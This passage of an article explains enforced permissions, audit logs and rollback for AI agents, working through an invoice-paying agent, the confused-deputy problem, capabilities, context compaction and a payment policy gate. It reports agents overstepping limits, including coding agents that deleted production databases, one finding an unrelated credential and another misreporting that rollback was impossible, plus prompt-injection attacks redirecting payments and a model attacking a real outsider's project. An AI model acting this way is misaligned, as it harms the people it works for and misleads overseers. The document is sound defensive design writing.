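# Enforced permissions, audit logs and rollback for autonomous AI agents

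## Agents, permissions and the difference between advice and enforcement

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are ordinary software that can search a mailbox, change a database, send a message or move money. Companies now let agents do this work without anyone watching each step. An agent's permissions determine which of these actions it can take. Audit logs record what it did, and rollback returns it, or the files it worked on, to an earlier state after something goes wrong. Most of the ideas behind these controls come from the shared computers of the 1970s, whose owners had to stop one customer's program from reading or destroying another customer's files.

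Suppose an agent handles a company's supplier invoices. It reads suppliers' emails, pays about 40 invoices a day at an average of £200, enters each payment in a ledger and emails the supplier a receipt. It pays from an account that holds £500,000, and it can issue 20 payments an hour. A normal day's work therefore costs £8,000 and takes two hours at full speed. If the agent ran at full speed around the clock on invoices of the usual size, it would spend £96,000 a day and empty the account in a little over five days. The hourly rate doesn't limit the size of each payment, so unless somebody caps the amount, paying a single false invoice for £500,000 would empty the account at once.

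### How an agent acts

The model only produces text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer lists the available operations and the form their inputs must take, the model chooses when and how to call one, and other code carries it out. Each request, known as a tool call, includes arguments such as the account to pay, the amount and the invoice.

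The harness is the ordinary code around the model that builds its prompt, runs its tool calls and stores its state. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) uses the word in this sense for the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* calls the surrounding program the "agent", so readers of vendors' documents should check what a writer means by that word. The loop is the same under either name. The model either gives a final answer or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting tools.

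For one invoice, the harness puts a supplier's email into the prompt. The model writes a call to pay £212.40 to an account. The harness reads that text and uses the company's credentials to send an instruction to the payment service, which makes the payment. The harness then adds the service's confirmation to the prompt, and the model writes a call to add a line to the ledger and another to email the receipt.

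A model only outputs text, and ordinary code always has to act on that text before any money moves. Until that code runs, software can still inspect the text and discard a bad decision.

### Advisory and enforced rules

Suppose the company does not want the agent to pay suppliers it has never dealt with. It can write "never pay a new supplier" into the agent's instructions, or it can keep a table of approved bank accounts in the payment service and have the service reject payments to any other account. The instruction is an advisory rule, meaning text that the model is supposed to follow but that nothing else enforces. The table is an enforced rule because software outside the model applies it, so a forbidden payment fails whatever the model outputs.

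Whether a rule is advice or enforcement depends on what happens when the model writes the forbidden call anyway, not on how the rule is worded. With only the instruction in place, the harness sends the payment, but with the table in place, the service returns an error.

Anthropic distinguishes advice from enforcement in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Users write standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, which the program loads at the start of each session, and Claude treats the file as "context, not enforced configuration". The client program enforces the rules in its settings regardless of what Claude decides. Anthropic recommends keeping CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence, a weakness that would be unacceptable in a payment limit. It also recommends writing specific instructions, which Claude follows more consistently, and removing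 contradictions, because Claude may pick one side arbitrarily. An organisation can install a central file that developers cannot exclude with the usual setting, but the file does not load if a developer starts a session with CLAUDE.md loading switched off.

Advisory rules are useful for tasks that need judgment. Software can compare an account number with a table, but it has much more difficulty with "query anything that looks odd for this supplier", which a model can often do well. However, a company should not count such an instruction as a control, because agents do break plainly worded instructions. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar complaint about the computers of their day in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that many commercial systems had features that prevented mistakes but nothing that would stop a determined user, and they did not count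 such features as security.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles for protecting information. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents and errors, and it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of an airline reservation clerk who can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but cannot print the list of everyone who holds a reservation. A police request for the list therefore has to go to the right level of management. The restriction leaves the decision with the person who ought to make it, without implying any suspicion of the clerk. Permissions for AI agents often serve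 the same purpose.

The invoice agent needs to read one mailbox, pay suppliers the company already knows, add lines to the ledger and send receipts. It does not need to delete ledger lines, approve new suppliers or read payroll mail. Access to money is a privilege too. The agent normally spends £8,000 a day, so it does not need access to £500,000, which is about two months' spending. An account holding a few days' money would be enough.

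Fail-safe defaults, another of the eight principles, explains why the company should keep a table of approved suppliers rather than a table of known fraudsters. If a clerk leaves an honest supplier out of the approved table, the supplier goes unpaid and complains, but a fraudster missing from the fraudster table gets paid, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

### The confused deputy and ambient authority

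A program can properly hold a permission it needs and still use it for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX. The company's billing information, (SYSX)BILL, was in the same directory. A user learned that file's name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered everything in SYSX, and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

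None of the obvious fixes works. Making the compiler reject file names in other directories would block users who had good reasons to send output there. Rejecting names in SYSX would block any users who might have legitimate access to that directory, and the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Rejecting BILL would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and someone would have to revise the compiler for each new one. Tymshare then added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

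In his diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence on its home directory, and no way to specify which one it was using. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for power that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. When a Unix program asks to open a file, the request succeeds or fails without the program choosing a credential to present.

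The invoice agent is the same kind of deputy. It pays with the company's credential but takes the account number from a supplier's email. If a fraudster poses as a supplier and says its bank details have changed, the agent may use the company's credential to pay the fraudster, much as the compiler used its own licence to write to a file that a user had named.

The problem is worse when the deputy is a language model, because nobody can fully repair the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls these models "inherently confusable". In a prompt injection attack, a model follows an outsider's text as an instruction, such as a hidden line in a job applicant's CV that tells the model to approve the CV. Programmers fixed SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by using queries that keep instructions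 and data apart whatever the input. A language model has no such division, because it receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text from which it predicts the next.

David C concludes that designers should put more effort into deterministic safeguards outside the model, and should judge the possible harm by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. With the invoice agent's tools, an attacker could issue 20 payments an hour. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to that party's. Taken strictly, this rule would stop the agent from paying invoices, since no supplier has the right to pay itself from the company's account. The company would have to separate reading invoices from issuing payments, or have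 something other than the model authorize each payment.

### Capabilities and access lists

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. (In security, the word means a grant of a specific right over a specific resource, rather than a model's skill, as in most writing about AI.) The usual alternative is an access control list, which names the people and programs that may use an object.

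On paper the two look interchangeable. Both seem to record the same table:

| | Payment service | Ledger | Supplier table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | pay | add lines | read |
| Finance manager | pay | add and correct lines | read and change |

An access list is a column of this table, kept with the resource, and a set of capabilities is a row, kept with the person or program.

Miller and colleagues argue that the likeness between access lists and capabilities is misleading because it hides a difference in how requests work. Under an access list, a program names the thing it wants and the system looks up whether that program may have it, so the name can come from one party and the authority from another. A capability carries the name and the authority together. With capabilities, Tymshare's compiler would have held one for STAT and received another from each user for the debugging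 file. A user with no right to BILL would have had no capability for it to pass to the compiler, so the attack would have failed without any check on names. Similarly, a purchasing system could give the invoice agent a right to make one payment of a fixed amount to one supplier for each invoice that matches an order. An account number in a stranger's email would not give the agent a right to pay that account.

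Miller and colleagues point out that a program can still become a confused deputy if it holds many capabilities and tries each in turn until one works. An agent with 40 payment rights might use the wrong one, though the money would still go to a real supplier, in an amount the company owed. Some systems also represent a capability as a plain string of bits, which can be sent anywhere that data can. A language model could copy the string from its prompt into an email, so the harness should keep the string and show the model only a label.

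Critics have also objected that an owner cannot take a capability back. Miller and colleagues agree that this is literally true but describe a workaround. The owner gives out access to a forwarder, a small piece of software that passes requests on to the real resource, and later switches it off. The holder then loses access to the resource, as does anyone to whom the holder passed the capability. A company that wants to halt an agent halfway through a batch of payments needs something like this, and will often have to build it into the harness because most existing systems still rely on ambient authority.

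### The reference monitor

Every permission needs some component to check it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the requirements for such a component. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, so Anderson's panel assumed an attacker who already had legitimate access to the machine and could run programs on it, much like an agent that has gone wrong.

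The panel's reference monitor checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user or program may do. It must be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough for complete analysis and testing. The panel found that GCOS III, on the HIS 635 computer, did not meet these requirements. The hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but programs had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that check suspended. Even if the supervisor is counted as the monitor, it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it.

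Later writers list four properties, which *Multiple independent levels of safety and security* (2005), a conference paper, abbreviates to NEAT: non-bypassable, evaluatable, always invoked and tamper-proof. The addition, non-bypassable, makes a separate property of something Anderson's panel mentioned in passing, that nobody should be able to circumvent the mechanism. The US government's catalogue of security controls keeps the original three. According to CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of the catalogue's entry, the reference monitor is not in the low, moderate or high baseline, so an organisation can meet any of them without having one.

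The properties raise fairly concrete questions about the invoice agent's payment check. Can the agent reach the money by another route, such as a command line on a machine that holds the bank credential? Does the check run on retries, refunds and scheduled payments? (Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted checks during recovery and maintenance, and distrusted systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check.) Can the agent edit the supplier table? Can an engineer test the check completely? An engineer can do so if the check only compares the account number and amount with a table. A second language model that reviews each payment may catch a lot of fraud, but nobody can test it completely, so it does not meet Anderson's standard.

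### Six controls for the invoice agent

Six kinds of control put these ideas to work on agents. For the invoice agent they would do the following:

1. Limits on what the agent can do would hold it to known suppliers, ordinary amounts and a daily total not far above £8,000.
2. A separation between proposal and execution would let the model draft a payment and leave the sending to other software, after a person's recorded approval where the company wants one.
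3. Checks that the agent cannot bypass would stand in front of the account itself, so that no payment reaches the money by another way.
4. Separate personas and roles would keep the agent that corresponds with suppliers, under its own instructions and in its own tone, from also holding the power to pay them.
5. An audit log would record each email, request, decision and payment where the agent cannot alter the entries, so that an auditor could later establish why £212.40 went to a particular account.
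6. Rollback would return the ledger and the agent's stored notes to a saved copy after a bad run, though the payments and receipts already sent would stay sent.

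## Sorting the rules: which are enforced and which are only advice

A company that wants these six controls should first find out which ones it already has. It may have fewer than its managers think, because rules for an agent accumulate in prompts, policy documents and people's heads, and the wording of a rule doesn't show whether software enforces it.

### Taking the inventory

Sorting the rules is mostly clerical work:

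1. Collect every rule the agent is under. Look in its instructions, in the files and tool descriptions that the harness loads, and in the company's own payment policy. Also ask people what they assume the agent can't do, since nobody writes down a rule that seems too obvious to need it.
2. Turn each rule into the tool call that would break it, complete with arguments.
3. Find the software that would refuse that call. Note its name, the table or setting it consults, and who can change that setting. If there is no such software, mark the rule advisory.
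4. Check that the software covers the whole rule. "Pay only approved suppliers, and only for goods that have arrived" is really two rules, and a table of bank accounts enforces just one of them.
5. Send the forbidden call by hand, on a test account, with the model out of the loop. If the call succeeds, the rule is advisory, whatever the documentation promises.

Suppose the company with the invoice agent has set up its table of approved bank accounts, and has given the agent a ledger login that can only add lines. Its inventory might begin like this:

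| Rule | What would refuse the forbidden call | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only approved accounts | Payment service, using the supplier table | Enforced |
| Issue at most 20 payments an hour | Payment service's rate limit | Enforced |
| Never change or delete a ledger line | Ledger database, through the agent's login | Enforced |
| Pay no more than the invoice says | Nothing | Advisory |
| Get the finance manager's approval above £1,000 | Nothing | Advisory |
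| Send receipts only to the address on file | Nothing | Advisory |
| Query anything that looks odd | Nothing | Advisory |

Three of these rules are enforced whatever the model writes, but together they still let the agent send £500,000 to an approved supplier in a single call. The approval rule is the most likely to mislead people. Requests for approval arrive only when the model sends them, and the payment service would accept the same call without one. The finance manager sees these requests every week, so she naturally concludes that large payments can't go out without her approval.

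### Rules with no control behind them

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, did much of this sorting for 481 public CLAUDE.md instruction files found through a GitHub search in August 2026. A script picked out 4,661 candidate rules, which were lines and sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". A language model classed 870 of them as security rules and checked whether a built-in control in Claude Code's documentation could apply each one without extra code. It found such a control for 144 rules, or 16.6%.

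Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 candidates, without seeing the model's answers or each other's, and rejected most of the model's matches. Under the strict standard that Yan treats as the main result, 4.4% of the rules had a matching control (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Between 83% and 96% of the rules had no matching control, and most of that range comes from how strictly one defines a match.

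To pass the strict standard, a control has to cover the same action, target and condition as the rule, and the same person's approval. "Do not run rails credentials" passes, because a permission rule can block that exact command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" fails, because the built-in controls look at commands and file paths and can't read what a commit contains. A rule to run a publishing command only when cutting a release fails too. Claude Code can block the command or ask about it every time, but no setting knows whether this is a release. By the model's more generous count, 31.5% of the rules on destructive commands had a match, against 6.9% of the rules on authorization and approval. (One of the practitioners sorted a sample of the rules into the same groups and often disagreed with the model, so this comparison is shaky.)

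The study measures only whether a matching control exists, and some developers will never have switched it on. Other teams will have covered an unmatched rule with a hook, a small program that runs before a tool call, or with automated tests on submitted code, but Yan counted neither. The script also missed about a third of the security rules in the 50 files a practitioner read in full. The projects were mostly small and recent, so a bank's files might look better. On a second collection of files, the model's figure rose to 25.1%, still a minority.

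Firm wording was no guide to whether a rule had a control. Yan grouped the rules by the first of the script's search words to appear in each, and the model found controls for 23% of the "never" rules and 7% of the "must" rules. Yan calls the file a "write-only channel" because a developer who types a rule gets no feedback on whether anything will enforce it, whereas a programmer who makes a mistake in code gets an error message.

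### Advice that drops out of the prompt

An advisory rule can work only while it is in the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. When a long task fills the window, the harness usually replaces the history with a summary written by a model, a step developers call compaction. A rule given during the conversation survives only if the summary includes it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction* with an agent that could list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest deletions and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, they sent a scripted message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction,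 and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had dropped it.

Wang and colleagues then planted constraints in long histories of chat, tool use and web research, and the compactors they tested kept an average of 17% of them. Results varied widely. Methods that don't use a language model to write the summary kept almost none, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the material. Many of the histories were separate conversations on similar topics, joined to fill the context window, and the compactors kept more constraints when the topic drifted less.

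Summaries seem to preserve rules better in real sessions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 coding sessions between people and agents and found that the next summary kept 81% of the 269 constraints the users had given. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Losing the last two kinds is worse, because an agent can work out what it is building by rereading its files, but an instruction like "don't touch the billing folder" may exist only in the conversation.

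Repeated summarizing loses more rules, because each summary draws on the last one and nothing restores a lost rule. On a benchmark whose instructions included three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one, and by the tenth about two were missing, even though the model was prompted to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than the older GPT-5.3-Codex, so newer models may write better summaries. Compaction doesn't account for all the cheating, though, because the agents that cheated in these runs had started before the first summary.

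Where a rule is written also affects how long it stays in the agent's context. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reloads its system prompt and the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after each compaction, when it summarises the conversation. Rules tied to particular files, and CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, are lost in the summary and return only when the agent next touches a matching file. So the invoice agent would probably keep its standing instructions through a long day. But by four in the afternoon it might have lost a message the finance manager sent at nine, asking it to hold one supplier's invoices until she has spoken to them.

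How much does losing a rule change what an agent does? Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, varied the two relevant conditions separately. They gave five models ordinary office and engineering tasks in a simulated environment, always with a permitted way to finish the job. In some runs the history stayed intact, and in others a summary left out the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. In some runs a forbidden action would work if the agent tried it, and in others the environment offered no such action. With 300 runs for each combination, the share in which the agent broke a limit was:

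| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in view | 0% | 9% |
| Limits lost | 0% | 55% |

The left-hand column is zero by design, because an agent can't do what the environment doesn't allow. The case for enforcement is that this holds whether or not the model remembers anything. Telling the agents that the work was urgent raised the overall rate by only about three percentage points.

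The right-hand column also includes evidence that advice can work. In a follow-up on ten other kinds of task, including customer refunds and orders to suppliers, agents whose summaries omitted the limits broke them in 62% of runs. When Ying and colleagues put the limits back and changed nothing else, the agents broke none in 250 runs. A summary that kept the limits worked as well as the full history.

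A harness can therefore greatly improve compliance by storing the rules apart from the conversation and adding them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues built a version in which a small model reads each user message and copies any constraint into a separate list. The list captured more than 90% of the constraints, and answers to test questions complied with them at least 93% of the time. Any team that relies on advisory rules should do something similar. The rules are still advisory, however, and a failure rate of up to 7% could affect many invoices.

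### Advice that the model reads and breaks

Keeping the rule in view doesn't settle the matter. In the inbox experiment, restating the instruction straight after compaction cut unapproved deletions from 30 sessions in 100 to 13, not to zero. In the first of Ying's experiments the agents broke limits they could still read in 9% of the runs where they had the chance. (The contrast with none in 250 is a warning in itself, since a compliance rate measured on one set of tasks may not carry over to the next.)

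A blunter prohibition can fail too. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking skills at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the project of a real person who had no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation, editing the model's summary of its own work to make clear that the target was real and unconnected with the test. Even when they added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, the model went on attacking in 3 of 25 runs. A company would more often put such a ban in the standing instructions.

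### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells reservation software to car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers depended on. There are two first-hand accounts. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours later, before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the version of Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after Railway had recovered the data.

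The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is roughly a virtual disk. For that it needed a token, a string of characters that Railway accepts as proof of authority, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. It sent a single request, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

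PocketOS's agent worked under a rule never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, so a literal reader could say the rule didn't cover deleting a disk through a hosting company's interface, but its intent was clear. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted the rule and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane also cites Cursor's documentation, which described guardrails that could stop destructive shell commands, but the agent sent its deletion request with such a command and no guardrail stopped it.

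The two accounts differ on the token, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning that the token could do anything more. He also writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token in effect gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. This one covered the whole account, the widest setting available. Abdelwahab concedes that the token-creation page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

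Both can be largely right. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database. But the tokens Abdelwahab lists limit only where they work, not what they can do there. If the domains belonged to the production system, a token limited to that environment could apparently still have deleted the production disk. Only his fourth option, a sign-in for outside applications, comes with detailed permissions.

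No later safeguard stopped the deletion. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a request sent by software took effect at once. The same request removed the volume's backups from view. Crane understood from Railway's documentation that wiping a volume also wipes its backups, so he restored a copy that was three months old. On a Saturday morning, his customers had people arriving to collect cars under bookings that no longer existed. Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters, and it eventually recovered everything. Backups are a reliable safeguard only if the agent's credentials can't reach them. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software.

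An inventory taken the day before would have found two rules. "No destructive commands without being asked" was advisory, because no software would have blocked one. "Work on staging can't touch production" probably wasn't written down anywhere, and it was false. But someone who checked only the written rules would have missed the token, because no rule mentioned it. The inventory needs a second pass that lists every credential on the machine and everything each one can do.

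Replit, another maker of coding agents, had a similar accident in July 2025. Its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, during a freeze, although he had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically keep development and production databases separate, rather than by giving the agent a sterner instruction.

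### What 99.9% amounts to

Most of the failure rates so far come from tests designed to provoke failure. Suppose the invoice agent does far better and follows an advisory rule in 99.9% of payments. If each payment is independent, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 payments is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 40 payments a day, the agent makes 1,000 payments in 25 days.

Over a year the agent makes 14,600 payments and can be expected to break the rule about 15 times. To bring the chance of any breach in a year down to 1%, its failure rate would have to fall to about one in 1.45 million payments. Showing that with 95% confidence would require observing about 4.4 million payments without a breach. Ying's 250 clean runs are good evidence that visible rules help, but an agent with a true failure rate of 1.2% would produce 250 clean runs about one time in twenty. At that rate the invoice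 agent would break the rule about every other day.

The payments won't be independent, though. An attacker tries one wording after another until an email works, and then he uses it again, so the 99.9% that the agent achieves on honest invoices is little evidence of how it does on his. Errors also have shared causes. If a summary drops a rule in the morning, the agent makes every payment that afternoon without it, and if a new version of the model misreads one supplier's invoices, it will misread all of them.

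Clustering of this kind can make an agent look safer than it is. An agent that loses the rule on one day in 1,000, and then breaks it in all 40 of that day's payments, still keeps it in 99.9% of payments over the long run. But the chance of any breach in 25 days falls from 63% to about 2.5%, so a month's trial would most likely find nothing wrong. Both agents have the same compliance rate, yet the company would want to prepare quite differently for the one that can commit 40 breaches in a day.

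### What the company gives up

With an enforced rule, the company can work out the worst case in advance. If the payment service refuses anything above £1,000 and allows 20 payments an hour, and a manager checks the account every hour, the company can lose at most £20,000 between checks, however the model behaves. If the £1,000 cap is only a sentence in the prompt, the worst case is £500,000, and the manager can only say that such a loss is unlikely.

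An enforced rule also produces a decision that somebody can audit. When the payment service allows or refuses a call, it can record which rule it applied and what it found. When a model follows advice, there is no separate check to record, so the log shows a payment of £900 but not whether the model considered the limit, forgot it or never saw it. Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle this, because it composes its explanation when asked. The "confession" that Crane published is a plausible account of what went wrong, but the model produced it after the decision, and an auditor shouldn't treat it as a record made at the time.

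Responsibility is unclear for much the same reason. Someone owns the supplier table and can be asked about it if a fraudster's account gets in. After the PocketOS deletion, though, Crane blamed Cursor for its guardrails and Railway for its tokens, while Abdelwahab pointed to the token's broad permissions but admitted that Railway's design had encouraged them. Both have a point. No one had ever decided that a coding agent could delete production storage, so the deletion couldn't be traced to anyone's decision to allow it.

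Recovery is also harder when a rule is only advice, because investigators have more to check. If an agent was told never to change a ledger line but its login allowed it to, an investigator has to check every line the login could have reached, which may mean the whole ledger. A login that can only add lines would leave the old ones intact, so she would only need to check the new ones.

### The case for advice

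An enforced rule covers only the calls that somebody anticipated. Suppose an approved supplier sends an invoice for an ordinary amount, but the covering email says the firm stopped trading last week. Every check in the table above would let the payment through. A model that has read the email and been instructed to query anything odd may well stop and ask. Many of the rules in Yan's collection need similar judgment, for instance about whether a line in a log file reveals a customer's secret.

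AI companies also try to train this kind of judgment into the model itself. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, a document it uses to train its general-access Claude models. It replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and it kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. The argument for explaining is that a model that has learned the reason for a rule can apply that reason to cases the rule's writers never imagined, while a model that has learned only the rule will follow it even when that causes harm, or treat it as not applying. The agent at PocketOS had a rule about git commands but needed the reason behind it.

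A trained disposition is more durable than a sentence in the prompt because compaction can't remove it. It still isn't an enforced rule, because nothing else stops the model if it acts against its training.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. (Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.) When the PocketOS agent's credentials didn't work, it went looking for others instead. The rule is needed because enforcement can refuse a call but can't control what the agent tries next. An agent that treats each refusal as a problem to solve will keep trying other routes to its goal, and may eventually find one that the engineers overlooked. If the agent stops and reports the refusal, the engineers' mistakes will matter much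 less.

For each rule it leaves advisory, the company can write down how much harm a single breach could do and how anyone would notice it. "Query anything that looks odd" will always be advisory, and if the agent fails to follow it, the company faces no risk it didn't already have. But a single breach of the £1,000 approval rule could empty the account. Software can easily compare an amount with a limit and look for a recorded approval, so the company should build that check where the agent can't bypass it.

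## Setting the limits of what an agent can do

Building that check takes five decisions, each narrowing what the previous one allowed: which tools the agent sees, which arguments each call may carry, which resources the agent may touch, how long each permission lasts, and how much of its authority the agent may give to a sub-agent (a second agent it starts to do part of the work).

### Tools

The harness should offer the invoice agent's model four tools, for the mailbox, payments, the ledger and receipts, and refuse a call to anything else. This is more reliable than counting on the model to choose the least powerful tool, because an agent can't switch to a tool it doesn't have. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had standard tools and three more powerful ones, any of which would do the job, and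 the first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error. Labels showing each tool's privilege level often only delayed the switch to a powerful one. Labels combined with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, and raised the share of scenarios that agents completed without a powerful tool by up to 32.4 percentage points.

The agent needs the payment tool to pay suppliers, though, and a tool list that includes it still lets the agent send £500,000 in one call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in tests of a defence that picks the tools for each task in advance and hides the rest. In many cases only the arguments made a call harmful, so the defence either blocked a tool that the task needed or let the attack through.

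### Arguments

Three common toolkits for building agents let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but by default none of them checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. Mellafe Zuvic (*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, 2026) found this by reading the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. The paper calls choosing the tools "capability gating", which is different from capabilities in Hardy's sense. LangChain usually checks that arguments have the right form, so a payment with no account number would fail the check, but a payment to a fraudster's account could pass. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the kinds of action and the key the agent uses, but it forwards whatever amount and customer the model wrote. Stripe's own servers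 may check more, but the audit covered only public code.

A developer can add the missing check to any of the three. But someone who has chosen four tools with care may well think that is enough, and models do write the bad calls. Mellafe Zuvic built a replica of a payment agent and sent it an attack disguised as a routine finance update. Two cheap models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o-mini, each tried to redirect the payout in all ten trials. In a wider comparison, 12 cheap models attempted a forbidden action in 60% of trials on average, against 19% for 15 flagship models. A company might well pick a cheap model for an agent that pays 40 invoices a day.

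Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program that sits between the model and its tools and runs five checks in order. The first four check that the tool is in the policy, that the account and similar arguments are on the approved list, that the amount is an ordinary number within the ceiling, and that the call carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request. The fifth refuses any call that has not passed the other four, and ScopeGate treats an error in the checking as a refusal. The operator writes the lists, and no model output may feed into them, because a fraudster who can steer the model could otherwise add himself.

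Even checks this simple can go wrong. An early version of ScopeGate checked whether the amount was greater than the ceiling. It let through the value NaN ("not a number"), because NaN isn't greater than anything. The corrected version refused all 48 of Mellafe Zuvic's hand-made attempts to get round it, and all 29 forbidden calls from an attacking model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would pass that test about one time in eighteen.

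### The invoice agent's payment policy

The company's policy for its agent follows much the same order and adds a running total:

```
Allowed tools: read invoice mailbox, pay, add ledger line, send receipt.
Refuse a call to any other tool.

To send a receipt:
    refuse unless the address is the one on file for that supplier

To pay (account, amount):
    refuse unless the account is in the supplier table
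    refuse unless the amount is an ordinary number above £0
    refuse if the amount is more than £2,000
    refuse if the amount, plus all payments in the last 24 hours,
        comes to more than £10,000
    otherwise add the amount to the running total and send the payment

If any check fails to run, refuse.
```

The agent can read the supplier table but can't change it. The daily limit is £10,000, a quarter more than the usual £8,000. It covers the last 24 hours because a limit that reset at midnight would let the agent pay £10,000 at 11:50 pm and another £10,000 at 12:10 am. The software must also finish checking each payment and updating the total before it checks the next one. Otherwise, two payments could each fit under the limit but together exceed it. The finance manager must still approve any payment above £1,000, but this policy can't enforce that because it doesn't hold a record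 of her decision.

Suppose the agent has paid out £6,300 in the last 24 hours when it makes three calls. First, it asks to pay £212.40 to a stationery firm. The firm's account is in the table, the amount is under £2,000 and the payment brings the 24-hour total to £6,512.40, so the payment goes out.

Then an email arrives saying that the firm has changed banks, and the agent asks to pay £640 to the new account. The policy blocks the payment before checking the amount, because the new account is not in the table. It would do so even if the email were genuine, and somebody would then have to telephone the firm and update the table.

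The firm's next invoice is for £91.00, but the model misreads it and submits a payment request for £910. The account is in the table, the amount is under the ceiling and the total is £7,422.40, so the policy allows the payment. The firm receives £819 too much.

Tightening the limits wouldn't help much with the third call. A ceiling of £900 would have caught it, but would also have blocked every legitimate invoice above £900 and missed a £60 invoice paid as £600. Checking the payment against the purchase order would work where there is one. Where there isn't, the policy only limits the size of the mistake. The most a single call can cost has fallen from £500,000 to £2,000, and the most that can be lost in 24 hours is £10,000, though a fraud that nobody notices for a week can cost £70,000.

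### Rules that change with the task

The invoice agent does the same job every day, so a person can write its policy once. A general assistant gets a different request every hour. Sending email is the whole point of "email Alice an update", but for "summarise my unread email" it is mainly a way for a hostile message to get data out. Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, therefore makes a policy for each task:

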